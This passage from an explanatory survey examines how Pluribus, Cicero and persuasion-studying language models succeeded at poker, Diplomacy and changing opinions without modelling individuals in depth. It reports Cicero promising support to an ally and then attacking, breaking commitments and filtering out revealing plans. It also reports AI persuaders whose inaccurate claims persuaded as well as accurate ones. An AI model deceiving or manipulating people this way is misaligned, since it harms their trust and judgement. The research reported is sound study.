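The models in the last section only predicted people. Other AI systems have won money from people, negotiated with them and changed their opinions. Some of the most successful represented almost nothing about the people they dealt with as individuals, so success at these tasks doesn't show that a system understood them.

### Poker without a model of the opponent

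*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Players can't see each other's private cards, so it helps to notice habits, such as betting heavily only with strong cards. But Pluribus played a fixed strategy that took no account of who its opponents were or how they had played earlier hands.

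Pluribus learned the core of this strategy by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. It began by playing at random. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have earned. If the player had folded and lost $100 when calling would have won $300, it added 400 to a running total for calling. It then chose actions with higher totals more often. To keep the calculation manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Training took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

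During a game, Pluribus searched for a better strategy for its current situation. It couldn't always search to the end of a hand, so beyond a certain point it assumed that each player would follow either the strategy it had learned or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. These four strategies were the closest Pluribus came to a list of opponent types, but it didn't estimate which one a particular person resembled. It used them only to avoid unbalanced strategies that an opponent could exploit.

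Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against thirteen professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at the game. The match gave them 12 days to study its habits. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, or $4.80 if the big blind (a compulsory opening bet) is $100, which Brown and Sandholm describe as a very high rate. The standard error was 0.025 even after a correction for luck, so the true rate is uncertain, but Pluribus also won when two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it.

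The minimax guarantee doesn't extend to six players, so Brown and Sandholm simply aimed for Pluribus to beat strong opponents. They didn't try to exploit individual weaknesses, because a player who departs from a balanced strategy to do so becomes exploitable too, and because the existing methods needed to observe far more hands than a person would. Pluribus could still profit when an opponent folded too often, but not as much as a player who noticed and started bluffing more. This probably reduced its winnings only slightly against professionals, and would have reduced them more against beginners.

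A fixed strategy is safe only if opponents can find few weaknesses in it. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems had beaten top players at the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat them as they gained experience. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called the six-player game poker's final milestone and said he would move on to other settings with many players. Three years later he helped create Cicero, which played Diplomacy, a game where players need allies.

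### Diplomacy and the need to fit in with people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. Every turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Players can support each other's units, so they need allies, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They explain that, with enough computation, self-play can find an unbeatable strategy for any finite, balanced two-player contest. In a game with allies, however, copies of a program may settle on conventions that people don't share, as one of the StarCraft teams invented signals that a newcomer didn't share. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this problem in Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several people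 because it didn't behave as human allies expected. They suggest that self-play was enough for six-player poker because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

Cicero therefore started from a model that imitated people. The researchers had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with messages, and trained the model to predict a player's moves from the board and the conversation. Imitation alone was unreliable, because the model could pick up accidental links between words and moves. Cicero corrected it by assuming that people also prefer moves that benefit them. The predicted probability of a move *a* is proportional to

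*τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *τ*(*a*) is the probability from the imitation model, *Q*(*a*) is the move's value to the player, and *λ* sets how closely the prediction stays to human play.

Suppose Austria has promised to support Italy, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack instead. Attacking is worth 0.1 more to Austria. If *λ* is 1, the probability of an attack rises only to about 22%. If *λ* is 0.1, it rises to 40%, and if *λ* is 0.02, to 97%. The value of each country's move depends on what the other does, so Cicero repeated the calculation for both players, averaging the results as it went.

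Cicero used the same calculation to decide how far to trust people, and had no separate part for detecting lies. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that it will and moves its own forces away. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England will agree only if France leaves two territories undefended, Cicero refuses to vacate them.

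Cicero also took account of who knew what. When it predicted another player's move, it used only the messages it had exchanged with that player, because the player couldn't see its other conversations. It had no access to conversations between other players, so it adjusted its predictions for the chance that they were coordinating.

For each opponent, Cicero had a list of likely moves for the current turn, derived from the board, recent moves and their messages. This was much more than Pluribus had, but far less than a model of a mind. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

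Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games in an online league, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The human players didn't know they were playing an AI, and only one mentioned suspecting it, after a game. They had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably made Cicero's occasional odd messages less noticeable.

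### What Cicero's language contributed

Cicero's planner chose a set of moves for Cicero and the person it was writing to, and a language model then wrote a message to fit. Cicero's own moves in the set were the ones it planned to make, so Bakhtin and colleagues describe its messages as largely honest. But it revised its plan after every message and played the latest version, so it could promise Italy support while planning to give it, then attack Italy a few minutes later. A filter also blocked messages that would reveal damaging plans.

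Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's success came from its use of language. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and recorded the moves each player planned before negotiating. They counted a move as persuasion if someone had suggested it and it wasn't in the player's original plan. They counted a broken commitment if a player promised a move and didn't make it, even if the player had simply changed their mind. They also asked people to mark messages they thought were lies.

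Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. People could also reliably tell that it was an AI. Bakhtin's players had not identified it as an AI, but Wongkamjan and colleagues had asked their players to look out for one.

Copies of Cicero also played 180 games against each other with different kinds of messages. Copies that could send messages about moves gained an average of 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) than copies that sent random messages from old games. The 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Copies of the same program may have less need to talk than strangers do, so this test probably understates the value of language in games with people. Still, the result suggests that Cicero won mainly because it planned well.

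### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

In more recent persuasion experiments, a general language model conducts the whole conversation without a separate planner. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied which model people talked to, how it had been trained, what strategy it used and whether it had information about the person. The table shows how much each change added to the shift in opinion:

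| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick its most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The information used for tailoring included people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions nine facts such as age, education and party. No method of tailoring added more than one point. Selecting replies with a second model added only 0.63 points for leading commercial models, much less than for open ones, so not every kind of training was far more useful than tailoring.

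Two of the strategies tested depend especially on attention to the individual. In deep canvassing, the model first draws out a person's views and listens. In moral reframing, it connects its case to the person's values. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The figure of 0.43 leaves out any gain from reading and responding to what people wrote, which the model could do even without the extra information. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. This advantage may have come partly from adapting to the person and partly from giving people more to read.

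### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was an AI. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies. The human persuaders included the best performers from a large online tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and prepared for about eight hours, and the best of them could win £1,000.

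| Human persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

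The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the different groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

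The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation but were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. They may have chosen claims better suited to the person they were talking to. But human persuaders who reported relying mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

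In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

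### Does influence need only a general model of people?

These experiments show that a system can change many people's opinions without knowing much about any of them in advance. A persuader can rely on evidence, which moves most people to some extent. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it didn't depend on one especially receptive group.

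Making many claims can also replace knowing the person. Hackenburg and Wagner's team suggest that people who are given more claims may be more likely to come across the arguments they are most receptive to. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing the lawyer's mind. The chance that at least one works is then 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37, though someone who knew him well might need only one claim. Neyman and Spencer's larger automaton similarly tried a vast number of sequences until one beat its opponent, without working out the opponent's rules.

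But tailoring may add little because current models are bad at it. In the last section, even 500 answers from a person did little to help a model predict how that person would answer new questions. A model that can't predict what will persuade someone can't make much use of personal information. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of donation appeals, found that personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of its two experiments. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If tailoring based on a mistaken idea of someone makes a message less persuasive, tailoring based on an accurate one might help more than the average of 0.43 points suggests.

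Other studies have found mixed results on how much it helps to tailor a message to the person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade, and others in which tailoring added little to a good generic message.

Changing an average is also easier than changing a particular person's decision. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. That would be a very good result for a political campaign. But at that rate, an assistant that has to persuade the lawyer to attend a meeting would still fail about half the time, and persuading someone else wouldn't help.

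### When facts alone are not enough

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal has three effects, for nine facts in total, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target prefers C at first. It will prefer B if it learns everything, and it will choose A only if it learns the right facts and not the others. The persuader therefore can't succeed by supplying as many facts as possible, and has to know what the target already knows and what it values.

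In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when the researchers showed it what the target knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. People did moderately well in both cases.

The researchers then replaced the program with people, who played the role of the target in the second experiment and decided according to their own values in the third. o3 did better than the human persuaders, although the difference was clearly significant only when o3 had information about the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 could persuade people through means such as rhetoric, without planning how to change their particular beliefs.

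The first experiment shows that knowing about the individual target matters when general arguments can't sway them. It is weaker evidence about current models, because o3 dates from 2025 and newer models may be better at asking questions before they argue.

### Which tasks reward knowing the individual

The scheduling assistant's job differs from these tasks in whose interests conflict, how long the contact lasts and how many people are involved:

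| Task | Interests | Contact | Parties | What the system used about each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker (Pluribus) | Opposed | Thousands of hands | 6 | Nothing specific to them |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | Partly shared | One game of up to two hours | 7 | Likely moves this turn |
| Political persuasion | The persuader wants a change of opinion | About 10 minutes | 2 | Their messages, sometimes a few facts |
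| Choosing a proposal (o3) | Partly opposed | One conversation | 2 | What they know and value, if it can find out |
| Arranging a meeting | Mostly shared | Months or years | 6, with the assistant | What affects the hours they can accept |

In a pure contest, an agent can use a balanced strategy instead of relying on knowledge of its opponent, and acting on a suspected weakness is risky. When people's interests coincide, the agent can ask them what it needs to know. Modelling individuals seems most valuable between these extremes, where others may cooperate but may also mislead. Cicero had to judge whether each ally would gain by breaking a promise, and the assistant has to make a similar judgement if the lawyer says he is busy all week.

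An agent has more chances to learn about someone, and to use what it learns, over long contact than in a ten-minute conversation with a stranger. It doesn't always need to use these chances, since Pluribus ignored 12 days of evidence about its opponents and still won. But the assistant has to keep its colleagues' goodwill. If it sends the lawyer 37 reasons to come to a meeting, he might come but then stop reading its messages. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

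The number of people matters less than whether the agent can still succeed if it fails with some of them. A political campaign can, but the assistant can't, because its meeting needs all five people. More parties also mean more conversations that an agent can't observe. Seven Diplomacy players form 21 pairs, and Cicero took part in only six of them.

### What success cannot show about the inside

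Brown and Sandholm's published account of how Pluribus works shows that it didn't read its opponents well, though its results alone could suggest that it did. Similarly, the later experiments suggest that Cicero's planning mattered more than its persuasion, though someone who saw only its scores and messages might think it won by persuading people.

A language model's design reveals much less about what it represents. When a model persuades someone, it may have inferred that person's values from a few messages or used arguments that work on most people. The small benefit of giving it extra personal information doesn't settle which. If a model has already inferred from someone's messages that he is a worried parent, telling it so will add nothing, even if it relies heavily on that fact.

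In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. These ratings don't show whether the AI had an accurate idea of how participants felt, because a model can produce sympathetic sentences without one.

A better test would show some people arguments the model wrote in reply to somebody else with the same initial opinion, matched for length and number of claims. If these were just as persuasive, responding to the individual would have contributed little. The model must have used something it learned from the person's messages if the substituted arguments were less persuasive. To identify it, researchers would still have to look inside the model and change it, as Prakash and colleagues did with beliefs in short stories.
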